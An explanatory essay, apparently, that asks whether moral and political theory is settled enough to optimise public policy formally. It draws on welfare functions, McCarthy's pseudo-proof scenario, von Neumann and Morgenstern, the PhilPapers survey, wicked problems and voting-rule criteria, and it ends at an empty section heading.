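# Are politics and morality understood well enough to optimise society by formal methods?

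## What it would mean to optimise a society by formal methods

Optimising a society by formal methods means writing down, in exact symbols, what makes one state of the society better than another, and then computing which available policy leads to the best state. Most of the methods come from welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks policies by how well people fare under them. Governments already use modest versions of these methods when they add up the costs and benefits of a railway or a safety rule. A more ambitious version would cover all public policy.

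Critics often object that the ambitious version is premature because nobody has a settled theory of morality or politics, meaning one that competent people in the field accept and use without reopening its foundations. Without such a theory, they argue, nobody has anything reliable to put into the symbols. To judge this objection, readers need to know something about what the symbols stand for.

### The parts of the problem

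Any such proposal needs a set of policies to choose from, a model of what each policy would cause, a measure of how good each outcome is, and a rule for choosing. In symbols:

choose p from P to maximise W(u₁(p), u₂(p), …, uₙ(p))

Here P is the set of policies under consideration, and p is any one of them. The people whose interests count are numbered 1 to n. The number u₁(p) represents how well person 1 would fare if the government adopted p, u₂(p) does the same for person 2, and so on up to person n. W takes all these numbers and returns a single score for the society. To maximise is to pick the policy with the highest score. Economists call W a social welfare function, or often a Bergson-Samuelson social welfare function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* credits the idea to the work of Abram Bergson in 1938 and Paul Samuelson in 1947.

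The u terms depend on a model of consequences. Someone has to predict what a policy will do to each person's income, health, leisure and so on, and then turn that whole bundle into a number. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, keeps these steps separate. His outcomes are lists of such bundles, one for each person. He deliberately simplifies them because nobody, even with a computer, can write down a full description of a possible world. Nobody knows for certain which outcome will follow either, so he represents a policy as a set of probabilities over outcomes. Ranking policies then requires a rule for combining the probabilities with the outcomes' scores. The simplest rule is to average the scores, weighted by probability, so a policy with a 70% chance of scoring 10 and a 30% chance of scoring 0 gets 7.

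The form of W matters a great deal. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's well-being. A prioritarian function first puts each person's number through a curve that flattens as it rises, such as the square root, and then adds, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. A third rule, leximin, compares the worst-off people first and looks at the next-worst only to break a tie. With invented numbers for two people and three policies:

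| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Sum of square roots | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1 | 26 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 9 | 25 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.3 | 10 |

The utilitarian picks A, the prioritarian using the square root picks B, and someone using leximin picks C. They agree on every fact and on every person's well-being. We can work out mathematically what follows from each rule, but not which rule to use. Adler, who favours prioritarianism, says that the choice between such rules is an ethical one, and that the legal authority to make it belongs to officials or institutions such as a president or a legislature.

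### What "socially efficient" means

People who want to avoid talking about ethics often call a policy socially efficient, meaning roughly that it gets the most benefit for society from given resources. The phrase has more than one meaning, so a project that gives Ann £100 and costs Ben £60 can be efficient in one sense but not in another.

A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The project alone is not a Pareto improvement, because Ben loses. If Ann pays Ben £60, he is back where he started and she keeps £40, so the project together with the payment is a Pareto improvement. Any payment between £60 and £100 would work.

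Most public policies hurt somebody and compensate only some of the losers, so the Pareto test gives no answer for nearly all of them. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a looser test. Kaldor asked whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Ann could compensate Ben and have £40 left. Hicks asked whether the losers could have paid the winners to give the change up. Ben could not, because he would pay at most £60 to stop the project and Ann would want at least £100. The project is therefore efficient in the Kaldor–Hicks sense, even if Ben is never compensated. The test is also called the potential Pareto improvement test (Feldman, *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*), because compensation only has to be possible.

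The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two basic flaws in the test. The first is that it can rank one situation both above and below another, and Tibor Scitovsky's 1941 repair still allowed circular rankings. The second is moral. The Pareto test is enough if Ann pays Ben, so the compensation test is needed only when she doesn't, and then the fact that she could have paid is little comfort to him. The test also favours the rich, because they can offer enough money to compensate almost anyone in theory.

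Efficiency can also mean the highest score on a social welfare function, and then the result can depend on Ann's and Ben's incomes. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its rulebook for appraising public spending, includes a formula for weighting gains and losses by income. The weight for a group is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3. If Ann's group is at the national median, her £100 gain counts as £100. If Ben's group has half that income, his weight is 2 to the power 1.3, about 2.46, so his £60 loss counts as £148 and the net gain of £40 becomes a net loss of £48. The weighted total becomes negative once the median income of Ann's group is about one and a half times that of Ben's. Officials who use the weights must show the weighted and unweighted figures side by side.

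Adding up consumption without weights is also an ethical choice, because it gives everyone's consumption equal weight. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, an article on what goals AI systems should have, show that this sum is itself a utilitarian social welfare function, the one in which an extra pound does every person the same amount of good.

### McCarthy's student

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, imagined life in a society that had solved these problems. He drafted the memo *Mathematics and Objectivity in Human Affairs* in 1971, kept the scenario unchanged in a 1974 version, and rewrote the piece as *Mathematical Objectivity and the Right of Initiative* (1988).

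In one imagined case, a very clever high school student thinks the United States should admit foreign tourists without visas, to cut red tape and promote good will. The student asks a computer console for the present policy and the reasons behind it. The console returns a set of sentences in a formal but readable language, with a "pseudo-proof" that the policy serves the country's interests and fits the accepted principles of justice. A pseudo-proof is like a proof except that some of its steps assume things that are merely plausible. After much work, the student finds that one of the assumptions is not valid and constructs a pseudo-proof that visa-free entry would be better. A proof-checking program accepts it. The next morning, the head of the Immigration Service learns from his own console that a stranger has constructed a pseudo-proof against his policy. If he ignores the challenge for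 a month, it goes up a level in the hierarchy. His staff examine the assumptions, everyone eventually finds the new ones more plausible than the old, and the policy changes.

This is a more modest use of formal methods than the formula above might suggest. The computer checks only that the steps follow, and people still judge whether the assumptions are believable. The student only has to show that one alternative beats the policy in force, which means ranking two options rather than searching the whole set P for the best policy. A society that kept accepting such challenges would improve its score step by step without anyone computing the maximum.

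McCarthy traced the aim to Leibniz, who hoped at the end of the 17th century that people would one day say "Let us calculate" instead of arguing. McCarthy thought ordinary logic was the wrong tool because its conclusions still follow when you add more facts, whereas a good case for a policy such as visa-free entry can fail when someone raises a consideration that the student left out. In the 1988 version, he put his hopes in non-monotonic logic, which was then less than ten years old and permits conclusions that later facts can overturn, but he acknowledged that those hopes might prove illusory.

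The scenario rests on five conditions, "some of which are rather distant", as McCarthy admitted:

1. A formal language exists that can express facts about policies and their effects, and that lets people derive which policy is better.
2. People agree on the criteria that make one state of affairs socially better than another, and have formalised them to a sufficient extent.
3. The public has enough confidence in all this for government to use it.
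4. Existing policies have formal descriptions, and the formal arguments for them are public.
5. People who want to affect policy widely understand the technique.

In 1988 he added a sixth, that a computer program can check the arguments.

### Which conditions hold in 2026

None of the original five holds across public policy, though some hold in corners of it.

A formal language for policies and their effects exists for taxes and benefits. OpenFisca is a software platform that turns tax and benefit law into code. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Union site on digital public services, it can compute what a household owes or receives and, with survey data, what a reform would cost and who would gain or lose. French members of parliament use simulators based on the same principles. *From Paris*, an article on those tools, describes how users compare current law, the government's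 proposal and their own amendment, both for invented test households and for the whole population. Another simulator shows how a change in the law would affect the finances of all 36,000 French municipalities. These tools clearly resemble the student's console, but they calculate sums of money that follow from rules by arithmetic. No comparable program derives good will from visa policy, and the simulators leave the user to judge which policy is better.

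Work on describing existing policy formally has also begun. Lindqvist (2026), in *Rules as Code in practice*, reports on a Dutch conference where more than 250 policymakers, lawyers and technologists discussed how European governments are turning laws into machine-readable code. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) is a step towards a shared framework for this work, and suggests that AI may make it possible to convert and maintain legal rules at a scale that used to be difficult. This code captures the rule but not the argument for it, where progress has been more modest. In *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, reports that the government now consistently publishes business cases for major projects, for the first time. These are ordinary documents that citizens can read and dispute but a proof-checker can't process.

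People do not agree on the criteria, and recent events have made agreement less likely. In November 2023 the US government revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, and recommended income weights much like the British ones, with an exponent of 1.4. As Febrizio, Hay and Xie recount in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025), the revision began to apply to new proposals in March 2024, and the government rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version. If Ben's group again has half the median income, an agency using those weights would have reported a loss of £58 on Ann and Ben's project. Without them it reports a gain of £40. In April 2025 the budget director, Vought, revoked the 2023 guidelines for judging federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) and went back to those of 1992. These quick reversals were due to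 a change of administration rather than any discovery in economics.

Britain has its own open question about how much to discount benefits that arrive later. The present rate is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, and an independent review has recommended 3.0%. A benefit of £100 arriving 30 years from now is worth about £36 today at the present rate and about £41 at the recommended one. That difference could decide whether a long-lived railway is judged worth building.

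Public confidence in formal methods is mixed. UK departments must follow the *Green Book* when they propose significant spending, so government does use such methods. But regional stakeholders complained for years that the method held back investment outside London and the south-east, and HM Treasury has responded by playing down its main summary number, the ratio of benefits to costs. Officials may no longer reject a project because the ratio falls below some threshold. A project can be good value even when its measured costs exceed its measured benefits, since some benefits have no price. Officials may also use such figures only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective, not to rank a hospital against a railway. The summary of Adler's *Measuring social welfare* (2019) describes full social welfare functions as common in economic research but "not (yet)" in government practice,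 though the British income weights are a partial exception.

The technique is far from widely understood. HM Treasury found that local and regional governments lack the analysts to write good ordinary business cases, let alone pseudo-proofs. OpenFisca is aimed first at economists, developers and researchers. But McCarthy expected most challenges to come from professionals at affected businesses and institutions, with the student as an untypical case, so this condition may be less demanding than it seems.

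Computers can check formal arguments, so McCarthy's sixth condition holds for any argument written in a formal language, but the difficulty is in translating arguments into such a language.

Better software, more publication and more training could in principle fix most of these shortfalls. The exception is the lack of agreement on what makes a society better, which gives the objection most of its force.

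### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. To optimise a society by formal methods, people need a ranking of outcomes and a model of what each policy causes.
2. No settled theory of morality or politics supplies the ranking or the model.
3. Acting on an unsettled formalisation does worse than the available alternatives.
4. So optimising a society by formal methods is premature.

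McCarthy would have accepted most of the first two premises. In the 1988 version, he held that politics could one day be as objective as engineering, "but not yet", because the science it would need did not exist and would not exist soon. His example was the death penalty. Arguing that it deters crime helps conservatives get elected, while arguing the opposite helps liberals, and social science is too weak to withstand political pressure from either side. By contrast, both liberals and conservatives accepted the engineers' finding that failed O-ring seals had destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

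However, a society needs only a ranking that settles the choice in front of it. Korinek and Balwit point out that a society may agree that A is better than both B and C while having no view about B against C. This partial ranking is enough to choose A. How badly a society lacks the ranking it needs will therefore differ from choice to choice.

People usually leave unstated premise 3, that a formula would do worse than whatever the government would otherwise use, but the argument fails without it. The lack of a settled theory means that a formula might be wrong, but governments also lack one when they rely on a minister's judgement, a party's manifesto, a referendum or inertia. That lack alone therefore doesn't show that a government should hold off from the formula. Someone has to compare the formula with the alternatives, and even careful writers skip this step. Korinek and Balwit warn that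 imposing a bad welfare function will cause social harm, however good the intentions. This is surely true, but they don't ask how that harm compares with the harm from deciding in some other way.

One might accept the premise because a formula can repeat one mistake across a whole country, or because it can make a contested value judgement look like a calculation. McCarthy gave another reason in his remarks on Marxism, which he regarded as a failed attempt to wish a science of politics into existence. He thought its claim to objectivity was too weak to withstand the people who wanted to use it for power, and that a new attempt might fail in the same way if its science were too weak. A reason against the premise is that formal methods can make a policy easier to challenge. The student could attack the visa policy only because its assumptions were written down, as those behind an official's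 hunch are not. Which reasons are stronger depends largely on evidence, and the answer may differ between tax credits and criminal justice.

"Too poorly understood" also covers three kinds of ignorance, each affecting a different part of the formula. The first is ignorance of facts, such as whether Ann will gain £100 or how many more tourists would come without visas. It affects the model of consequences, and research can reduce it. The second is ignorance of values, which affects the u terms. Adler describes three families of theory about what makes a life go well: good experiences, satisfied preferences, or certain goods that are worth having whether or not one enjoys or wants them. We could forecast the visa policy's effects perfectly and still not know which theory is right. The third is ignorance of how to combine people's interests, which affects W. Two officials could agree on what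 will happen to Ann and Ben, and on how good or bad it is for each, and still disagree about whether her gain justifies his loss.

In practice the three get mixed up. The UK government presents the 1.3 in the British formula as an estimate, from international evidence, of how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. So it is a claim about how much good a pound does, which is partly a matter of fact, even though it looks like a moral weight in favour of the poor. A prioritarian would accept the estimate and then ask for more weight for a separate reason, which is that Ben is worse off.

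Finally, people who raise the objection may mean "not yet" or "never". McCarthy meant "not yet", as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had about economics in 1944. He wanted people to keep trying, and thought it might be time to give up if 10,000 years went by without success. He attributed the arguments for "never" to wishful thinking by people discouraged by the difficulty of social science. Others think the obstacle is permanent. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, for example, argued in 1973 that social problems are "wicked" and have no definitive statement to formalise.

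Anyone who says "not yet" has to explain what being ready would look like, as McCarthy's conditions do. To defend "never", someone has to show that the obstacle can't be removed, and the argument has to address the right kind of ignorance. For example, a proof that no rule can fairly combine everyone's preferences would leave open whether anyone can predict the effects of a visa policy. The two sides may well agree on what a government should do this year, but they disagree about whether the research is worth doing, since "not yet" is a reason to start even if success is 10,000 years away.

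## The view that the theory is not ready yet

The view that a science of politics is premature is nearly three centuries old. In *Of Civil Liberty* (1741), Hume suspected that the world was "still too young" to establish many general truths in politics. People had less than three thousand years of experience, and he thought Machiavelli had gone wrong because he knew only ancient tyrannies and small Italian states. Hume still offered the opinion that public debt threatened free governments more than absolute ones, since an absolute prince could declare bankruptcy at will. But within fifty years a debt crisis had helped to bring down the French monarchy, while Britain's parliament went on borrowing.

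Hume could already say that the subject was young, so a case for waiting today has to say what exactly is missing.

### What was missing in 1944

The most careful attempt to do so came from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They founded game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they asked why mathematics had done so much for other sciences and so little for economics.

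They thought part of the trouble was vagueness. Economists often stated problems so loosely that nobody could tell what the problem was, and there is no point in using exact methods on unclear concepts. One of their examples was the slogan that society should aim at the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number. Taken literally, this requires maximising several things at once, which usually no option does. In the earlier table of three policies, person 1 does best under policy A, with 25, and person 2 does best under policy C, with 10, so no policy gives both the most they could have. Choosing between the policies requires deciding how much each person's good counts, which is what a social welfare function specifies. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being answers the complaint, but only by taking a side on the ethical question that the slogan left vague.

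Economists had also used the mathematics badly. Some tried to show that an economy has an equilibrium by counting equations and unknowns, although equal numbers of each don't guarantee a solution. For example, x + y = 1 and x + y = 2 are two equations in two unknowns, but no values of x and y satisfy both. Others translated a prose argument into symbols and then did no mathematics with it, which left the argument no stronger.

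Economists also lacked the facts they needed. Newton's mechanics depended on Kepler's work, which depended on the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which followed several millennia of systematic observation of the sky. Economics had no comparable record, and von Neumann and Morgenstern saw no reason to expect its path to be easier.

They saw no use in pretending that anyone in 1944 knew how to stabilise employment, raise the national income or distribute it adequately. They complained of an "unhealthy practice" of applying theories to social reform where the theories were no help. They thought economists should start as modestly as physicists, who had learned mechanics by studying something as trivial as falling objects. Economists should first test a theory on elementary cases whose answers nobody doubts, then apply it to slightly harder ones, and only much later use it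 to predict something new. By this standard, a government that wants to optimise a whole society with a formula would be skipping the earlier stages.

This is a strong case for waiting, but the same pages reject the idea that mathematics can never apply to human affairs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the usual arguments for that idea, such as the importance of psychology or the lack of measurements, "utterly mistaken". A sceptic could have made almost all of them about physics in the 16th century. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did expect social science to need new mathematics, perhaps as important as calculus, and wrote in 1944 that repeating the tricks of physics would probably fail. Morgenstern still held this view in 1970, when he wrote, in a passage quoted by the economics site Mises Wire, that methods developed for physics were unlikely to work on social problems because people, unlike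 atoms, fight and cooperate.

They also denied that a science needs a complete theory before it can use mathematics. Physicists had no universal theory and would have got nowhere if they had insisted on one. They worked on particular problems that were "mature". So the lack of a settled theory of all politics doesn't show that every part of politics is unready for mathematics.

### The state of moral theory

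John Stuart Mill had made a similar complaint a century earlier. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he wrote that only the subjects concerning human beings were still discussed in vague, popular terms. He called these subjects the moral sciences, meaning the human sciences, including psychology and economics (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). He compared politics to medicine before physiology, when doctors asked which drug cured which disease without knowing how a healthy body works.

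Mill was therefore complaining mainly about ignorance of facts. He was also more pessimistic about calculation than von Neumann and Morgenstern, because he thought that the causes at work in a society were too many to compute and that nobody could put precise numbers on them. He thought even a perfect social science might not yield a single general rule for governments, because circumstances differ so much from case to case. Yet he thought the time had come to start, since knowledge that is far too weak for prediction can still be a valuable guide.

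The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage because belief in God had prevented the free development of moral reasoning. Nobody could yet tell whether people who studied it would all come to agree, as mathematicians do, but he thought it reasonable to have high hopes. In *Non-Religious Ethics*, Rosen (2013) quotes and disputes this passage. Allan Gibbard, reviewing Parfit's later work in the London Review of Books, added that a mature ethics might take generations, like any science.

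Parfit's own work shows one gap in the theory, which is how to compare policies that lead to different populations. The formula in the previous section numbers the people from 1 to n, as though the same people would exist whatever the government did. But a large change in energy or housing policy affects who meets whom, and so which children are born and how many. Suppose one policy leads to a million people with a well-being of 100 each, and another leads to 200 million people with a well-being of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living. The totals are 100 million and 200 million, so a government that maximises the total should choose the second. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average avoids it but also has absurd results. If everyone's life is so bad that the average is −10, adding a person whose life is at −5 raises the average, although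 that person would be better off never having been born. Parfit admitted that he had not found a theory that avoids all such problems, though he believed that he or others could.

Thomas Nagel, another philosopher, was even blunter. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, one of The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, he said that we are at a "very primitive stage of moral development", and that it is a fantastic conceit to think we already know the basic principles and only have to apply them. He also said that running individual lives from the point of view of all humanity "seems premature". But his reasons only partly support the view that the theory is not ready yet, because he expected each person's own point of view to keep its moral importance for as long as people differ from one another, and more research won't change that.

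Philosophers today are still divided. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* include these figures for those who accept or lean towards each answer:

| Question | Answers | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of right and wrong | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | 1,741 |
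| Political philosophy | egalitarianism 44%, communitarianism 27%, libertarianism 13% | 1,537 |
| Abortion in the first three months | permissible 82%, impermissible 13% | 1,122 |
| Capital punishment | impermissible 75%, permissible 18% | 1,122 |

Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Deontologists believe in duties and rights that hold even when breaking them would have better results. Consequentialists judge acts only by how good the results are. Respondents could choose more than one answer. If we count only those who chose exactly one, virtue ethics gets 25%, deontology 20% and consequentialism 21%. Another 34% gave some other answer.

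The split matters because the formula ranks policies only by their outcomes, as a consequentialist would. Most of these philosophers did not endorse consequentialism, so they disagree about whether to use such a formula as well as which one. But the question was about ethics in general, not politics in particular. Nagel, who isn't a consequentialist, thought political morality should be more impersonal than private morality, so some of the other philosophers might accept the formula for a transport budget and still refuse to run their own lives by it.

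### Facts or values

Someone who calls politics poorly understood may be thinking of a policy that would reduce inequality but slow growth. Economists can try to estimate both effects, but estimates alone can't settle whether less inequality is worth the lost growth. On one view, most political disputes are like this, so what we lack is agreement about values.

The opposite view is that people usually argue about whether such a trade-off exists, and rarely about whether it is worth making. One side says that the policy will slow growth, and the other replies that inequality is what slows growth. Some people want harsh prisons to deter crime and others want prisons with classes and workshops to rehabilitate prisoners, but both want less crime. Researchers could compare the reoffending rates of the two kinds of prison. If most disputes are like this one, we mainly lack evidence.

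The second view is probably right about what people say, but what people say is weak evidence of what motivates them. Someone who believes that criminals deserve to suffer has a reason to want harsh prisons whatever the reoffending figures show, and may still talk about deterrence because it sounds more respectable. A better test would be to ask people whether they would change their minds if their opponents were right about the facts. The PhilPapers respondents were not asked this about capital punishment, so the 75% who reject it may include people who think it doesn't deter murder and people who would reject it even if it did.

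Two other questions in the survey come closer to a test, because they fix the facts in advance. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. PhilPapers reports that 63% would switch the trolley and 13% would not, while only 22% would push the man and 56% would not. Even with the facts fixed, large minorities disagree with the majority. The majority view also changes between the cases, although the choice in both is between one death and five. A formula that only counts lives would therefore contradict most of these philosophers in the second case.

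So even well-informed people who agree on the facts can disagree about values, though we can't tell from the survey how much of ordinary politics depends on such disagreement. "Not yet" therefore means different things for different policies. For prisons, it may mean that we should run some trials first. For the trade-off between equality and growth, we would learn from trials only how much of one we would give up to get more of the other.

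### The lesson of heat

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's favourite reply to people who said "never" is also a problem for people who say "not yet". They observed that before the mathematical theory of heat existed, physicists had worse prospects of measuring heat than economists had of measuring economic quantities in 1944. Precise measurements came out of the theory. People started with only the feeling that one thing is warmer than another, and nobody could have guessed from this that heat would need two numbers, one for temperature and one for quantity. A warm bath holds more heat than a cup of boiling water, though its temperature is lower.

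If physicists had refused to formalise heat until they understood it, they might never have understood it. This seems to contradict the lesson from astronomy, where the observations came first. The history of heat involved both early formalisation and prior observation, as von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged later in the chapter. Thermometers gave physicists a rough but usable scale, which helped them develop thermodynamics, and that theory then improved the measurements by fixing the scale's absolute zero.

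Their chapter contains a small example of the same process. Economists at the time generally thought they could rank a person's preferences but could not measure how much stronger one preference was than another. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would offer her a choice between coffee for certain and a cup that could hold either tea or milk. If she finds the two offers equally good when the chance of tea is 60%, then coffee is 0.6 on a scale where milk is 0 and tea is 1. Her preference for coffee over milk is therefore one and a half times as strong as her preference for tea over coffee.

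The method works only if Ann can always say which of two prospects she prefers, or that she finds them equally good. As they noted, it also gives no basis for comparing her utility with anyone else's, so we can't use it to find out whether she would enjoy the tea more than Ben would. Still, a little theory had given economists a way to measure something that many of them had thought unmeasurable.

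All this is a good reason to study formal theories of politics and morality, but a much weaker reason to govern by them. Physicists with a bad theory of heat mostly wasted their own time, whereas a government with a bad welfare function can harm millions of people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw no conflict between developing a theory themselves and criticising people who applied theories too soon.

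### How much agreement would be enough

Mill counted a question as settled only when everyone who had followed the proof accepted the answer. No theory of ethics comes close to meeting that standard, and a government that demanded it could hardly adopt any policy. It is more reasonable to require agreement only on the part of the theory that a decision depends on. The survey suggests that such agreement is much easier to reach, since philosophers split three ways over the theory of right and wrong but largely agree about capital punishment.

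But people can agree and be wrong. Rosen gives the example of slavery. Almost everyone now accepts that it is wrong as firmly as they accept that the earth goes round the sun, but people in the ancient world agreed just as firmly that it was justifiable. If they had formalised their morality, it would have permitted slavery. The consensus among philosophers on capital punishment might likewise reflect the politics of their profession more than any special knowledge.

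Disagreement doesn't prove ignorance either. Nagel pointed out that people disagree most where the answer affects their interests, and moral answers nearly always do. We should therefore expect fierce disagreement about morality even if there are moral truths, just as people once fought over whether the earth goes round the sun and still fight over evolution. In the PhilPapers survey, 62% of philosophers leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral truths, so most of them seem to agree with Nagel. But this doesn't help a government much, because it would still have to work out which side of a moral dispute, if either, knows the answer.

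Scientists can often settle such disputes with evidence. Climate scientists, for example, can be confident even though many people don't believe them, because they can test their theories. Parfit thought that we know moral truths by intuition, and Rosen asks how anyone could tell whose intuitions are sound. Rosen also doubts that religion was ever the main obstacle, since secular thinkers also disagree about life and death, justice and equality. The survey supports him, since only 19% of respondents lean towards belief in God, which is too few to explain a three-way split over moral theory.

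*Moral Epistemology* goes further and denies that mathematics, science or history can be a model for moral knowledge, because the aim of moral knowledge is to work out how to live together. On this view, moral progress comes more from changing our motives and practices than from describing the world better. If so, ethics may never have an equivalent of Tycho Brahe's astronomical observations, and anyone who says a theory of values is not ready yet needs to explain what else would make it ready.

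One possibility is to follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's stages. Before using a welfare function on hard cases, people could check that it gives the right answer in easy ones, such as a cheap vaccine that saves many children. They could then try it on slightly harder cases and see whether they accept its more surprising answers after thinking them through. They could start now, one area of policy at a time, and would learn where a formula fails. The method's weakness is that it relies on our being right about the easy cases, and people have been wrong about cases that seemed easy to them, such as slavery.

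### Whether waiting is neutral

Governments can't put off their decisions until the theory is ready. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that nobody knew how to stabilise employment. That same year, the British government published a white paper committing itself to high and stable employment. The doctors in Mill's example also had to treat patients before anyone understood physiology.

Whether a government should wait before using a formula depends on how soon better knowledge will come and how easily it could undo a mistake. With invented numbers, suppose that a formula has a 60% chance of making things better than the present method by 10 points a year, and a 40% chance of making them worse by 12. Suppose also that after five years researchers will know which it is. Over 30 years, the average results are:

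| What the government does | Average gain over the present method |
|---|---|
| Adopts the formula now and can't go back | 36 |
| Waits five years and adopts it only if it works | 150 |
| Adopts it now and drops it after five years if it fails | 156 |
| Never adopts it | 0 |

Waiting is far better than a permanent commitment, which is the strongest practical point in favour of "not yet". But it is slightly worse than a trial that the government can end. If the formula had only an even chance of success, the trial would do harm on average during the first five years, and waiting would be 5 points better. This assumes researchers can learn whether the formula works without a trial. If they can't, a government that waits still won't know in year six.

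The example is too simple because it assumes that everyone agrees on how to count the points. Five years of evidence could show that a prison policy had reduced crime, but not how many points to give for less crime or how many to take away for harsher treatment of prisoners. Nobody can say whether it will take five years or five hundred to gain the missing knowledge about values, and the longer it takes, the weaker the case for waiting. Some philosophers have therefore proposed methods for acting while we are still unsure which moral theory is right.

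Waiting may also slow the theory's development. In *Ethics as an Autonomous Theoretical Subject*, Nagel observed that urgent questions of social policy lead many people to theorise about the basic principles of ethics. If governments kept formal methods away from real decisions until the theory was finished, philosophers would lose some of the hard cases that help them make progress.

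## The view that morality and politics can never be fully formalised

People who think a complete theory of morality and politics can never exist argue that social problems can't be stated definitively, that good moral judgement doesn't follow rules, or that some goods can't be measured on a common scale. If any of these arguments is right, even a researcher with perfect data couldn't complete such a theory, and a government has no reason to wait for one.

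### Problems that nobody can finish stating

The idea of a wicked problem comes from Rittel and Webber (1973), who argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail. In their view, scientists deal with "tame" problems. A chemist analysing an unknown compound knows what would count as an answer and can tell when she has found it. Rittel and Webber thought that nearly all public policy problems lack these features, and called such problems "wicked".

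Rittel and Webber used poverty as one example. If a government defines poverty as low income, it then has to ask why some incomes are low. If the regional economy is weak, the problem is about investment and jobs. If workers lack skills, the problem extends to the schools, and if they are too ill to work, it extends to the health service. Each cause suggests its own remedy, so the way officials state the problem partly determines which remedy they choose. Rittel and Webber concluded that a wicked problem has no definitive statement, because to write one you would need to know every possible solution first.

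Even "low income" can be defined in more than one way. British statisticians count a household as in relative poverty if its income is below 60% of the median. Suppose the median is £30,000, so the line is £18,000 and a family on £17,000 is poor. A recession then cuts the median to £27,000 and the family's income to £16,500. The line is now £16,200, so the family no longer counts as poor, although its income has fallen by £500. An official who measured poverty by what the family can buy would conclude that it had become poorer. A government trying to minimise relative poverty could reduce it by making people in the middle worse off.

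Wicked problems also have no stopping rule. A chess player can stop at checkmate, but planners can always look for a further cause of poverty or a better remedy, and they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. People can only judge a policy better or worse, not true or false, and they judge by their own interests and values. An economist can be wrong about how many households fall below the poverty line, but nobody can prove that 60% is the wrong place to draw it.

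Finally, every attempt at a solution changes the situation. A government can't build a motorway to see how it works and then put everything back, because by then people have lost their homes and businesses have moved. This is a problem for the five-year trial in the previous section, which was proposed on the assumption that a government could drop a failed formula without further harm.

Some of these properties are less damaging than they sound. Physicists have no stopping rule for their theories either. Some policies are also easier to undo than others, and a government can reverse a change to a bus fare much more easily than a motorway. The lack of a definitive statement matters most, because every part of the formula depends on how someone has described the problem. But a provisional description may be good enough to work with. Rittel and Webber wanted planning to be an argument among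 the people affected, who would gradually arrive at a picture of both the problem and the solution. McCarthy's student could take part in such an argument and challenge the government's definition of poverty as well as its assumptions about tourists, but would have no test for deciding which definition is better.

A critic writing in the Swedish Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* agrees that templates and simple rules won't easily solve complex problems, but thinks the concept of wicked problems rests on an outdated pessimism about social science. This criticism is fair for factual questions. Economists can now find out much more than they could in 1973 about whether a training scheme raises incomes, for example, but that doesn't help them decide where to draw the poverty line.

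### Nine voting rules and nine criteria

Gaertner (2017), in *Wickedness in social choice*, looked for wicked problems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective choice. This field is a good test of the idea because it already has exact descriptions of the voters, their preferences and the rules, which should make it the part of politics most likely to be tame.

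In one of Gaertner's examples, seven voters rank four options. Option y beats each of the others by four votes to three. Option x loses to y but beats each of the other two by six votes to one. We could say y should win, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. But under the Borda count, which gives three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none for a last, x wins by 15 points to 12. We know how every voter ranks the options, and we still have two reasonable answers.

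Gaertner compared nine voting rules by nine criteria, such as whether a voter can ever get a better result by staying at home. No rule met all nine, as one would expect from the impossibility theorems about such lists of criteria. But the comparison did show that the Borda count does at least as well as plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, on every criterion and better on two. Gaertner acknowledged the objection that voters under the Borda count are tempted to rank a strong rival last dishonestly.

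To go further, someone has to decide how much each criterion matters. Counting how many criteria each rule meets would treat the criteria as equally important, which Gaertner expected many scholars to reject. It would also put simple majority voting first, with seven out of nine, although two of the seven hold only when voters' preferences follow a certain pattern. Majority voting can also rank the options in a cycle, which leaves no winner. Gaertner called weighting the criteria a wicked problem in its own right. He concluded that a definitive verdict would require a higher theory for judging the criteria, and that nobody has one.

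So he mostly agrees with Rittel and Webber. However, his work shows how mathematics can help with a problem that has no final answer. Suppose you insist that a rule always produce a result, choose any option that beats every other option head-to-head, and never choose one that loses to every other. Of the nine rules, only the Copeland method, which picks the option that beats or ties with the most rivals, meets these demands. If you also insist that the whole electorate choose x whenever two halves of it would each choose x, none of the nine qualifies. You can't use the mathematics to decide what to insist on, but you can use it to work out what your demands commit you to and whether they can all be met.

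### Judgement without rules

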